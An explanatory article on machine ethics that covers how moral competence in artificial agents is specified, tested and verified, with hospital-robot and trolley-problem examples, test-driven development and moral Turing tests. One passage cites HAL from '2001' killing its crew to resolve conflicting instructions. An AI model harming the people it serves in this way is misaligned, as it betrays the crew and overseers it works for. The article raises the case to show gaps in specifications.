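# Methods for specifying and verifying moral competence in artificial agents

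## What does it mean to specify and verify moral competence?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically, as distinct from how people should behave when they build and use them. It draws on moral philosophy and computer science, and is also called machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics. Researchers have written programs that rank a robot's options by how bad they are and programs that extract moral rules from examples, and they have proved that particular programs will never break particular rules. All of this work needs a statement of what the machine ought to do and a way to check that the machine does it.

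Moral competence is harder to specify than most engineering goals. A good chess computer wins games and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans floors, but moral behaviour has "no clear task specification", as Allen, Wallach and Smit write in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006). For example, it is unclear whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if its owner's errand then goes undone, or whether the owner should be able to change that in the settings.

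People study this subject to build moral competence into robots and other AI systems for practical use, and to understand ethics better. *Exploratory moral code* (Welsh, 2019) gives both reasons, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, groups the field's motives in much the same way.

The practical aim is to prevent automated decisions from causing serious harm. After driving from Texas to California, Colin Allen tried to buy fuel and found that the credit card company's computer had flagged the card as suspicious. A phone call fixed the problem. Allen and colleagues ask how we would feel if an automated medical system denied someone we love a life-saving operation.

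The theoretical aim rests on the idea that writing a moral principle as a program exposes gaps that are easy to miss in prose. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, points out that a robot that applied this law thoroughly might have to roam the world preventing harm, or interfere with most of its owner's plans because they carry some risk. Allen and colleagues go further and ask how an ethical theory can guide people if nobody can implement it as a program. One reply is that people fill the gaps with judgement and common sense. This is probably right, but it means that the theory itself gives less guidance than it seemed to.

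### Performance and competence

Moral competence is producing morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations, whereas moral performance is producing them for any reason. Haas, Bridgers and Manzini applied this distinction to language models in *Nature* in 2026.

Two care robots on a hospital ward might both have never woken a patient. One keeps quiet when its sensors detect that a patient is asleep. The other has a timer that mutes its speaker from ten in the evening until six in the morning. Their records are identical as long as patients sleep only at night. If a patient naps at three in the afternoon, the first robot will keep quiet, but the second could wake them.

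A tester who wants evidence of moral competence has to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details, and see whether the output changes only with the relevant ones. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, gave UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, and is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

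*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding definition of moral competence, the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, whether or not the agent acts because of them. The difference is smaller in practice, since Kilov, Hendy and colleagues also criticize earlier tests for scoring a model's verdicts and neglecting its reasoning.

Neither definition lists the abilities that a competent machine would need. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, tried to supply the list by starting from people. They posit four components, given here with illustrations from the ward:

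- A system of norms, with the language and concepts to communicate about them. The robot has some representation of "do not wake sleeping patients", and of words such as "should" and "sorry".
- Moral cognition and affect. It can register that a visitor who shouts at midnight is violating a norm, and (in humans at least) some feeling goes with that.
- Moral decision making and action. It keeps quiet itself.
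- Moral communication. If it does wake someone, it can explain why, or apologise.

*Learning How to Behave*, by Malle and Scheutz, gives a later version of the framework with five elements: two constituents (norms and a moral vocabulary) and three activities (judgement, action and communication). Action is only one of the five, although Malle told Stacey (2014), in an interview for Brown University, that people normally think of moral competence as "doing the right thing". Action is also the easiest element for an engineer to test, and a robot could do well on it while lacking most of the others.

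### Kinds of agent, and ways of building them

Moor sorts machines into four types. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, and the devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), and normal adult humans are the prime example.

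Moor recommends explicit agents as the target for the field, because full agents may never exist and aiming for implicit ones would be "to be content with too little". On his account, explicit agents act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. This distinction is close to the one between competence and performance, but not identical. The ward robot with sleep sensors responds to the consideration that matters, but only through a designed reflex, so Moor would presumably class it as implicit. An explicit agent would have to handle the case where the patient is asleep and her heart medicine is overdue.

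Where the explicit type begins is debatable. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot that simulates the consequences of its possible next actions and picks one by fixed harm-minimising rules. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield classes it as explicit because he counts this as reasoning about ethics, but concedes that it is an "ethical zombie" which cannot justify its decisions afterwards. The concession matters because Moor thought a robot's justifications would be the most credible evidence of its competence, since humans disagree too often for their decisions to serve as the standard. Tolmeijer and colleagues object more fundamentally that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent at all.

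*Artificial morality* (2005), an early paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for building ethics into a machine, and the distinction is still used. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) explains the three strategies. In a top-down approach, the designer picks a set of rules, perhaps from an ethical theory, and builds the decision procedure around them. Ethical governors, which check an agent's proposed actions against moral requirements, are one example. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns right from wrong from examples or rewards, with no single theory to guide it. A hybrid approach starts with rules or values and modifies them.

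Top-down design is attractive because people can inspect it. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that it makes a machine's behaviour predictable and its decisions open to scrutiny. But someone has to turn "do no harm" into conditions a program can evaluate, and write down every piece of common sense the rule relies on. Allen and colleagues call the likely result "bounded morality", meaning that the machine behaves inoffensively only as long as each situation fits the constraints the designers foresaw.

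Bottom-up systems may adapt better to unforeseen situations. Charisi and colleagues doubt, with good reason, that these systems spare the designer the choice of a moral theory, because someone still has to decide which features of the data the system uses. A designer who feeds in the consequences of actions but not the motives has implicitly taken a side in moral philosophy. The more serious drawback is that it is hard to certify that a learned system meets any particular requirement.

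A hybrid of top-down and bottom-up methods might apply a fixed policy when someone could die and follow preferences learned from the owner when only the owner's autonomy is at stake. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues knew of no working hybrid. Bottom-up methods now predominate for large language models. *Morality in AI* (Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak, 2025) gives as examples fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer.

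### Specification, verification and validation

In engineering, a *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. *Verification* is showing that the system meets its specification, and *validation* is showing that the specification is the right one.

In the ward example, a nurse says not to wake the patients. An engineer cannot check a program against that instruction, because it leaves open what counts as waking someone and who is at fault if a patient stirs. So the engineer writes a specification that the robot never speaks while the patient in the room is asleep. One way to verify that the system meets this specification is *model checking*, an automatic search of every state that a model of the system can reach.

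Suppose that the model contains three yes-or-no facts: whether the patient is asleep, whether a medicine is due, and whether the robot is speaking. That makes eight possible combinations. The program is one line long. If, a moment ago, the patient was awake and a medicine was due, speak a reminder now; otherwise stay silent. The model checker begins at a starting state, works out every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, and continues until no new ones turn up. It tests the requirement at each. Here it soon finds a violation:

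1. The patient is awake, no medicine is due, the robot is silent.
2. The patient is awake, a medicine is due, the robot is silent.
3. The patient is asleep, a medicine is due, the robot is speaking.

The patient dozed off between the robot's check and its first word. This path is a *counterexample*, the most useful thing the method produces, because the engineer can see from it how the failure happens. Here the program is arguably fine and the requirement was too strict. The engineer loosens the requirement to say that the robot must never start speaking to a patient it last detected asleep. The search now finishes without finding a violation, which proves that the model meets the new requirement.

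Then one night smoke drifts into the room. The patient is asleep, so the robot stays silent.

The fault lies in the specification, which includes one thing the nurses cared about but omits another that they took for granted. The verification worked correctly. If the engineer had added smoke to the model as a fourth fact, the search would have covered sixteen combinations and succeeded again, because a silent robot cannot break a rule against speaking. Even a robot that was switched off would meet the specification. Only validation could have caught the omission, which means going back to nurses, patients and perhaps a fire officer to ask whether this is what they want from a robot at night.

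It is not even obvious whom to ask for moral requirements. Charisi and colleagues name regulators, designers and users as possible sources, who have different levels of technical expertise and possibly different ethics. They also suggest that a requirement could take the form of formal rules, example scenarios that test specific ethical choices, or a statistical envelope around a large number of test cases, but found no clear favourite. The British standard for ethical robot design, BS 8611, sets out the issues that designers should consider but does not prescribe the answers.

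Model checking has its own limits. Each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations to check, so thirty facts give more than a billion. Industry uses the technique widely, but Charisi and colleagues expect full proof to be unrealistic for complete, complex systems. A component that learns also needs a symbolic representation of what it has learned before anyone can verify it this way. Engineers can prove properties of a system's core parts and test the rest. Testing is less exhaustive than proof, but it can cover many more scenarios, including ones with real devices.

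### Moral theories and three cases

A few terms from philosophy recur in this work. *Utilitarianism* holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. *Duty-based ethics*, or deontology, holds that an action is right when it follows certain duties or rules, even if breaking one would lead to a better outcome. *Deontic logic* is the branch of formal logic that deals with what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

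Three imaginary cases also recur. They derive from the philosopher Philippa Foot's 1967 thought experiment about a runaway trolley, or tram.

- *Switch.* A trolley is heading towards five people on the track. A bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Lawlor (2022) traces this version to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's "Bystander at the Switch" of 1985.
- *Footbridge.* The trolley is again heading towards five people. The only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him.
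- *Hospital.* Five patients will die without organ transplants. A surgeon can save them by killing one other patient and taking the organs.

In each case one person dies and five live, so a program that only counts deaths must give the same answer to all three. Allen and colleagues note, however, that the trolley variants evoke different intuitive responses in people. Anyone who wants a machine to divert the trolley but leave the man on the bridge alone has to specify how the two cases differ.

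Researchers disagree about whether moral dilemmas belong in engineering at all. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that researchers misapply trolley-style problems when they use them to validate the decision-making of autonomous vehicles, because they misunderstand what moral dilemmas are for. The objection is strongest when a dilemma is used as a test case. A test case pairs a situation with a single response that counts as correct, and philosophers have argued about the trolley problem for nearly sixty years without agreeing on one.

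## How does test-first development work for moral requirements?

In test-first development, a programmer writes each test before the code that has to pass it. The software engineer Kent Beck described the method in a 2003 book, under the name test-driven development. It is appealing for machine ethics because a test case is much easier to write than a moral theory. A nurse who cannot define harm precisely enough for a program can still tell a programmer that a robot should not wake a patient to talk about the weather.

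### Beck's cycle

Critics kept attacking versions of the method that its author did not recognise, so Beck, in *Canon TDD*, spelled out the steps. Applied to the robot on the hospital ward, they look like this:

1. List the situations that the program should handle. A medicine is due and the patient is awake (speak). A medicine is due and the patient is asleep (stay silent). There is smoke in the room and the patient is asleep (speak).
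2. Turn exactly one item on the list into a test that a computer can run. The test sets up the situation, runs the program and compares the output with the expected answer. There is no code yet, so the test fails.
3. Change the code until this test passes, along with every earlier one. For the patient who is awake, one line is enough: always speak.
4. Tidy the code if it needs it. Programmers call this refactoring.
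5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty. The sleeping patient now makes "always speak" fail, so the programmer adds a condition that the patient must be awake. Then the smoke test fails, and the programmer adds an exception.

"Always speak" is deliberately simple, though it may look like cheating. In *AoAD2 Practice*, a guide for programmers, Shore recommends writing only enough code to pass the test, in steps so small that feedback arrives within a minute or two. Programmers still make mistakes, but they find them while there is very little new code to search. A silly program that passes every test is also evidence that the list is too short.

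Beck warns against turning the whole list into runnable tests at the start, because passing an early test may change a decision that all the others depend on. He also warns against running the program and pasting its output into the test as the expected answer. That would be especially bad in ethics, because the tester would be approving whatever the machine already does. Beck also thinks that the order of the tests can significantly affect the finished program, and that choosing the next one is a skill that comes with experience.

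The method does not help anyone think of the smoke. An engineer who left it out of a written specification could just as easily leave it off the list.

### Welsh's adaptation

*Ethics and Security Automata* (Welsh, 2018) brought test-first development into machine ethics. Welsh asks whether robots can correctly decide when to use force on people. A philosopher who has also worked in software for telecommunications companies, Welsh organized the book like a software project. Chapters on requirements and solution design come before four on development, and the book ends with testing and production.

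To adapt test-first development to moral requirements, the developer sets a clear scope, works in small increments that are as simple as possible, uses stubs (stand-ins that return a fixed answer) for components that are technically impossible, and stipulates the moral knowledge that the program needs.

Welsh described how this works in practice to Christoph Bartneck in *The Good Robot* (2020), an episode of the Human-Robot Interaction podcast. The program receives a report in which every relevant fact is already in logical form, such as that the trolley cannot stop and that the agent can throw the switch. The work does not cover sending a robot into the open world, where brand-new things might happen. People learn much of what is good and bad from pleasure and pain, but a robot has neither, so somebody has to write in its moral knowledge.

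Welsh starts with morally obvious cases. If dinner is over and someone asks the robot to stack the dishwasher, it should do so, and no rabbi, priest or imam would dispute this. Welsh thinks that most of morality is like this and that people overlook it because stories need conflict. Welsh, a former political staffer in Australia, compares it to parliament, where question time is a daily fight but about four in five government bills pass without argument. Starting with obvious cases also makes commercial sense, because people will buy a robot that does the dishes.

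Another reason to use obvious tests, and probably the most important one for testing, is that the programmer knows the program is wrong when it fails. If the test is controversial, the test itself might be wrong, and the programmer does not know which to change.

Even obvious cases take work to program. A robot should empty the bedpan of a patient who is too ill to reach the toilet, but to represent why, the developer needs an agent, a patient, an action, a state that is good for the patient and a state that is bad. The developer can then reuse these elements for harder problems. Welsh finds that Switch, the trolley case with a side track, requires little more than a value for human life and a value for throwing the switch. Welsh then asks how Hospital and Footbridge differ from Switch, and answers that the difference is risk. The people on the tracks have accepted some danger, whereas the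 man on the bridge and the patient in the hospital have not. "Innocence" is hard to define for a machine, but whether someone assumed a risk can be a yes-or-no fact.

Only some of the reasoning from the easy cases carries over to the hard ones. Stacking a dishwasher does not involve harming one person to help another, so no number of household tests would have led a programmer to the idea of assumed risk. The easy cases supply a vocabulary and later serve as regression tests. If a programmer dealt with Footbridge by forbidding the robot to do anything to people who have not accepted a risk, the robot would stop helping the patient with the bedpan, and the earlier test for that task would fail.

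Susan and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist, have long worked in a similar way. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, build principles from cases in which ethicists find the correct action clear. They think it is unfair to reject machine ethics because people disagree about extreme dilemmas, since many ethical problems do not involve life and death. Their website, Machine Ethics, lists the steps in order: collect cases on which people agree, find the relevant features and duties, form a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and only then put it into a system. In Beck's cycle, by contrast, developers have working code from the first case onwards, and a principle emerges, if at all, from rewriting that code.

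LaCroix objected that moral dilemmas make bad tests for autonomous vehicles. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of the argument, one use of such thought experiments is to clarify morally salient differences between cases. Welsh's search for what separates Footbridge from Switch fits that use much better than a scoreboard of right answers would. But a test still needs an expected answer, so the objection partly applies.

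Welsh told Bartneck in 2020 that the code worked on about 70 test cases and said this was the beginning of a long voyage that might take 40 or 50 years.

### The trolley, test by test

*Ethical Test Driven Development* (2020), by Highstead, West and colleagues, gives a worked example. It followed Highstead's master's thesis at Carleton University in Canada, *Toward Ethical Software Agents, One Test at a Time* (2019). The team wrote the program in ACT-R, a framework that psychologists use to simulate human thinking, largely with if-then rules. In the program, a simulated tram runs along a main track unless an agent throws a switch to send it down a side track.

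The agent starts with no code. In the test, one person stands on the main track. The tram runs straight and kills that person, so the test fails. The programmers then make the agent throw the switch every time. The tram takes the side track, nobody dies, and the test passes.

In the next test, the programmers put a person on the side track. The agent throws the switch as usual and the tram kills the person. So the programmers write two rules, one that sets the switch to the side track if someone is on the main track, and another that sets it to the main track if someone is on the side track. Now both tests pass.

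The final test is Switch, with five people on the main track and one on the side track. Both rules apply, but they require opposite settings of the switch. The programmers replace them with a comparison: throw the switch if fewer people are on the side track than on the main track. The tram kills one person and spares five, and the test passes. The earlier tests still pass because an empty track has fewer people on it than a track with one person.

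This test passes with one death, although any death counted as a failure in the earlier tests. Whoever wrote the expected answer judged that five lives outweigh one, and the code only had to match that answer.

Highstead and colleagues say that refactoring turned an "essentially deontological" agent into a utilitarian one. Both labels overstate what the rules contain. A rule about a stretch of track is hardly a duty, and utilitarianism is concerned with well-being, which involves more than the number of deaths. "Refactoring" also usually means changing code without changing the program's behaviour, but this change gave the agent an answer where it previously had only a conflict. Still, it did replace two rules about places with one rule about people, which would work just as well for a choice between twelve people and seven.

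The tests did less to force this outcome than it seems. The table shows how several programs perform in the three situations. Highstead and colleagues report the results they obtained during development, and the other results follow from the rules. The program in the last row is not theirs.

| Program | One person on main track | One person on side track | Five on main, one on side |
|---|---|---|---|
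| No code | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Always switch | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| One rule for each track | Passes | Passes | Rules conflict |
| Switch if fewer people are on the side track | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Switch if anyone is on the main track | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A program that always switches passes Switch, so passing that test alone is evidence of almost nothing. The program in the last row passes every test in the table without counting anybody, and it is arguably simpler than one that compares the numbers. It would also divert the tram away from one person and into five. Ruling it out requires a mirror image of Switch, with one person on the main track and five on the side track. Highstead and colleagues mention five test scenarios but describe only these three, so the mirror image may have been among the others.

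Software engineers can partly make up for weak tests by hiding some of them from whoever writes the code, and by deliberately breaking the finished program to check whether the tests fail. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, applies both methods to agents built on language models. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that TDAD revises the system prompt, the standing written instructions to the model, rather than product code. One AI coding agent turns a specification into tests, and another edits the prompt until the visible tests pass. A third then writes plausible faulty prompts, such as one that lets the agent skip an identity check.

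Rehan ran 24 trials on four agents with jobs such as customer support. Prompts that passed all their visible tests also passed 97% of the hidden ones on average. After Rehan changed the specifications, the average fell to 78%. The visible tests caught between 86% and 100% of the faulty prompts. By the same measure, the three trolley tests would miss at least the faulty program in the last row of the table.

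The trolley demonstration has only one tram, one agent, one switch and five scenarios, and the finished moral reasoning is a single comparison. The agent knows exactly where everybody is and what the switch does. Highstead and colleagues did not test the agent outside the simulation or compare the method with any other way of building it. They call the demonstration simple but expect the approach to work for more complex ethical rules. They may be right, but a program this small is easy to write by any method.

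### Adding Footbridge

Highstead and colleagues discuss Footbridge but did not build it. They expect the program to fail this test. The agent can now push a man off a bridge, which will kill him and save five people. The comparison favours pushing, but the expected answer is to leave him alone.

Adjusting the comparison cannot fix this, because a program that only counts deaths cannot distinguish Footbridge from Switch. The program needs some other fact about the situation.

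The simplest fix is to add a rule against pushing people off bridges. The program then passes every existing test. But when someone adds the Hospital case, the program fails by killing a patient for the organs, because the rule only covers bridges.

A better candidate is the principle of double effect, which Highstead and colleagues trace from Thomas Aquinas to Foot. It treats killing someone intentionally as worse than causing a death that one foresees but does not intend. Pushing the man uses his death to stop the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Welsh's assumed risk is another candidate. Both give the usual answers in Switch, Footbridge and Hospital, so a programmer would need another test to choose between them. In that test, the man on the bridge could be a railway worker who has accepted the dangers of the job. Double effect still forbids pushing him, while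 assumed risk presumably allows it. Test-first development is most useful for ethics when, as here, a programmer can write down a case on which two vague ideas give different answers.

It is less clear that the expected answer to Footbridge is right. Highstead and colleagues treat refusing to push as the human-like response. *Small-scale utilitarianism* cites earlier research in which about four-fifths of participants approved of pulling the lever in Switch and about half approved of pushing the man. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) drew on 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas and found the same qualitative pattern of preferences in every country, though its strength varied substantially. The data are good evidence that people see a difference between the cases, but they do not give a programmer an obvious answer to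 put in the test, which is a good reason to leave Footbridge until late.

Testing Footbridge late has a drawback, if Beck is right that the order of tests matters. If Footbridge had come first, a program that does nothing would have passed. That program would then have failed Switch, and the programmers would have had to ask how the two cases differ before they wrote a rule that counts deaths.

### The contrast with waterfall design

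Highstead and colleagues present their method as an alternative to "waterfall" development, in which each phase of a project finishes before the next begins. In a waterfall version of machine ethics, philosophers would first describe an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and reasons consistently. They would then give the requirements to engineers to implement in a machine.

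Highstead and colleagues object that this approach assumes the abstract principles will cover everything that happens in the real world. Even a sufficient set of principles would not tell an engineer how to apply them. For example, "Do not disturb patients" does not specify whether a blinking light counts as a disturbance, and an engineer may discover the question only after the philosophers have finished.

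In the test-first version, philosophers turn the ideal observer's judgements into specific tests and put them in a store called the Oracle. Programmers see only the tests, and send back any that are too vague to code. The philosophers also watch the agent in realistic simulations, in case it does something terrible that no test covers. Highstead and colleagues give the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which had instructions to answer questions accurately and to hide the discovery of alien contact. HAL killed the crew to avoid lying to them. A program could pass a separate test for each instruction and still kill the crew.

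The contrast is real but less sharp than it looks, because the ideal observer is still at the top of the process and somebody has to describe it before there are any tests. Welsh's book puts requirements and design before development, and Welsh told Bartneck that people need a requirements specification for a moral robot before they can design and ship one. Beck's cycle also begins with analysis, which consists of writing the test list. *The Generalize Step In TDD* (Beck, 2025) rejects the common criticism that the method has no place for design.

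Test-first development differs from waterfall design mainly because philosophers give programmers cases, and a programmer can come back with a question the same afternoon. Under waterfall design, the machine may be nearly complete before anyone notices that a principle about saving lives also recommends pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley.

Waterfall design may work well enough where the rules are already settled. Welsh thinks driving is such a case, because people mostly agree on what a car should do on the road, and the hard part is getting the car to recognise what is in front of it.

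### Can a decision be explained by its tests?

Another advantage of the method, according to Highstead and colleagues, is that people could in theory always explain an agent's action by tracing it back through the program to the test cases, and from there to the principles of the ideal observer. They did not demonstrate this, but the trolley program is small enough to try it on.

Test-first development works well for Switch. The agent threw the switch because fewer people were on the side track. The programmers wrote that comparison to pass a test with five people on the main track and one on the side track, and the test reflects the principle that fewer deaths are better.

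If two people are on the main track and three are on the side track, the agent leaves the switch alone and two people die. No test contains this situation, so the decision can be traced only to the tests that the comparison passed. But the rule "switch if anyone is on the main track" passed the same three tests, and it would have killed the three people on the side track. Because the tests are compatible with both decisions, they cannot explain the agent's choice, which came from the comparison.

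Refactoring adds to the difficulty. When the agent had one rule for each track, each rule corresponded to a test. After the programmers merged the rules, a single line of code corresponded to all the tests. The better the programmers generalise, the less closely any decision corresponds to a particular test.

So the claim is too strong. Tests can explain why a programmer wrote a rule, which is useful after an accident, but someone who asks why the agent acted as it did usually needs the rule itself. The Andersons take a more direct approach in Scientific American, where they suggest that a robot could refer to its ethical principles when people ask it to justify its behaviour, though this works only if the robot uses those principles to make its decisions.

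Highstead and colleagues more modestly suggest letting outsiders inspect the Oracle, and this suggestion holds up better. An inspector would not need to understand ACT-R to read three trolley tests and notice that none has people on both tracks with the larger group on the side track.

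## Who decides which answer a moral test should expect?

The robot on the hospital ward tells a patient that her heart medicine is due. She is thinking clearly, and she refuses it. The robot could accept her refusal, ask again in ten minutes or call a nurse. A programmer writing a test for this situation needs to know which response to expect, and Beck's cycle doesn't help with that.

Software testers call whatever supplies the expected answer an *oracle*. People who build or criticize ethical machines have discussed at least five oracles: the designer, local law, the "reasonable person" of the courts, ethicists and majority opinion. (Highstead and colleagues use the word for their store of finished tests, but someone still has to supply the expected answers in those tests.)

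### The designer, the law and the reasonable person

The easiest person to consult about the expected answer is the designer. Sean Welsh told Bartneck that a robot running his code would have his morals, and that he or his employer would be responsible for what it did. This arrangement can settle any case quickly and makes clear who is responsible. But if the designer is wrong, the test and the program are wrong in the same way, and the program passes.

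Welsh uses assumed risk to separate Switch from Footbridge. When Bartneck brought up a pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber car had killed at a spot where the software did not expect people to cross, Welsh answered, apparently as a joke, that the pedestrian had assumed the risk and deserved to die. He then called this "pretty harsh" and mostly took it back, but a designer in a hurry might have made it the expected answer in a test.

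For serious matters, Welsh prefers to use local law. A robot bound for Christchurch, New Zealand, should act in ways that would stand up in the magistrates' court in Timaru, a town down the coast. The law is public, and it settles cases of murder, kidnapping and arson without argument about moral theory. Welsh guesses that it covers a quarter to a third of ethics. New Zealand, like many countries, lets competent adults refuse treatment, so a hospital robot may not force a pill on a patient who refuses it, but the law probably does not specify whether the robot may ask again.

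The law can also be wrong. In 1850, the United States Congress passed an act that commanded citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. A robot that refused to help would have failed a test based on that act.

When statutes don't settle a case, courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. Welsh compares this imaginary person to the filler a decorator uses on cracks, and guesses that interpreting the standard makes up about nine-tenths of the law. If both of Welsh's guesses were right, written rules would settle only about 3% of ethics.

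The reasonable person standard is useful because it applies to situations that legislators did not foresee. Welsh's example is a trolley that must hit monkeys, Persian cats or an ape. Welsh suggests that a reasonable person might kill the fewest animals or might prefer to save the cats, so the standard allows at least two answers. In court, a judge or jury would choose between them, but a programmer has neither. The programmer could ask twelve people for a verdict, but then those people, not the standard, would be the test oracle. Welsh thinks that reproducing such reasonableness in a machine would be extraordinarily difficult.

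### Ethicists and majorities

The Andersons argue in Machine Ethics that ethicists should supply the answers, because making ethical decisions every day does not make someone an expert. An ethicist is more likely than a programmer to notice that a patient's refusal of treatment involves both her welfare and her autonomy, and to check the answer against similar cases.

Choosing the expected answer is difficult because ethicists disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program by the Andersons and a colleague that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. MedEthEx needs one definite verdict for each case, so it cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. At best, it approximates what its own trainer would advise, and other medical ethicists may reject that trainer's verdicts,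 principles or entire framework. *Limitations of Computational Morality* raises a more basic doubt, that the whole approach assumes moral expertise exists.

Using majority opinion avoids having to decide who is an expert. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online game, people around the world made nearly 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Edmond Awad, one of the researchers, has said the original purpose was only to describe people's preferences. But LaCroix recounts that a month after publishing the results, Awad and others proposed using such data to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote.

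A vote can supply an expected answer to any question that can be put in a survey. LaCroix objects that testing a machine against a vote measures how closely it matches the respondents' opinions, not how ethical it is. The respondents are also disproportionately people with easy internet access, and their opinions may change. The Moral Machine game asked players to choose between saving people of higher and lower social status. A majority preference for saving the higher-status person would be a poor reason to build that preference into a car.

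Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts might reply that social acceptability is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that the survey would then be the right tool, but complains that researchers often present such scores as if they measured ethics itself.

Language models can estimate what most people would think faster than a survey can, but their estimates may be inaccurate. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment led by Matthew Grizzard, who compared the predictions of two OpenAI models with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. The newer model was GPT-4o, which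 is now old, so current models may predict better.

### A common core with local variations

Welsh thinks a developer can use more than one oracle. A robot could have core tests that apply everywhere, such as those against murder and theft, and local tests for its country or household. For example, the local tests could allow a robot to cook pork for Welsh but not for a rabbi. Welsh imagines a buyer ticking a box to choose a moral code, much as people already choose a language in software settings.

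The proposal depends on Welsh's claim that most everyday morality is uncontroversial. Welsh suggests testing this by logging every moral decision in an ordinary day. For example, Welsh had promised to arrive for the interview at half past two, and did. Parking in the middle of the road would have been wrong, but it never came up as an option. If we count decisions this way, most everyday morality probably is uncontroversial.

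However, a list of agreed rules may contain less agreement than it seems to. Everybody agrees that murder is wrong, partly because people reserve the word for killings they consider wrong. They disagree about euthanasia, abortion and war. A test has to describe a particular killing, so the common core must consist of cases on which people agree, and these will be fewer than the shared vocabulary suggests.

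Local tests can also contradict the core tests. Dietary tests don't cause this problem, because keeping a kitchen kosher breaks no universal rule. But suppose the core tests require a hospital robot to keep patients' secrets, and a local law requires hospitals to report patients who have had an abortion. The robot must fail either the core test or a local test based on that law, so somebody has to decide which takes priority.

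### Comparing a machine with people

Dyoub and Lisi (2025) write in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* that most work on implementing machine ethics includes no evaluation or only an informal one. Evaluators can test a machine without first writing an answer key by comparing it with people.

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if human judges cannot distinguish its answers from a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*, in which the conversation is about morality. They noticed that a machine could fail by giving better answers than a person would. So they also proposed a comparative version, in which judges decide which answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

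*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) takes the expected answers from ethicists. The paper describes a program, also called GenEth, that works out a principle from cases ethicists have already decided. In its *ethical Turing test*, the program and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the program passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons set no exact threshold.

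Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients to take medication, responding to patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and deciding when a car should take control from its driver. One question was about a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit. Of the 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched those of the program, GenEth. The ethicist who worked on the project agreed with GenEth on all 28 questions, and the other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21.

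These rates are good, but agreement falls to 85% without the project's own ethicist, and the test was fairly easy. GenEth's dilemmas have two possible actions, so guessing would match an ethicist's answer about half the time. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which GenEth's principle is guaranteed to fit, so they test whether other ethicists accept the team's answers. Only the remaining 40% test whether the principle extends to new cases.

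A majority of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on each question, which the Andersons take as evidence of consensus. But at least one ethicist dissented on 11 of the 28 questions. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment, which is close to the problem on the ward. This shows that experts can disagree about quite routine care, but it does not refute Welsh's claim about everyday life, because the Andersons were looking for dilemmas.

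### Language models as moral advisers

Language models can explain a moral verdict in fluent prose, so they are natural candidates for the moral Turing test. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why an action was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best that the researchers had collected from 68 undergraduates.

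Before they knew that a computer was involved, the participants rated GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, fair, trustworthy and intelligent than the human-written ones, so the model passed the comparative test. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written half of the passages and asked which ones. Four-fifths of the participants identified the chatbot's passage more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test, perhaps because the higher quality of its answers made them recognizable.

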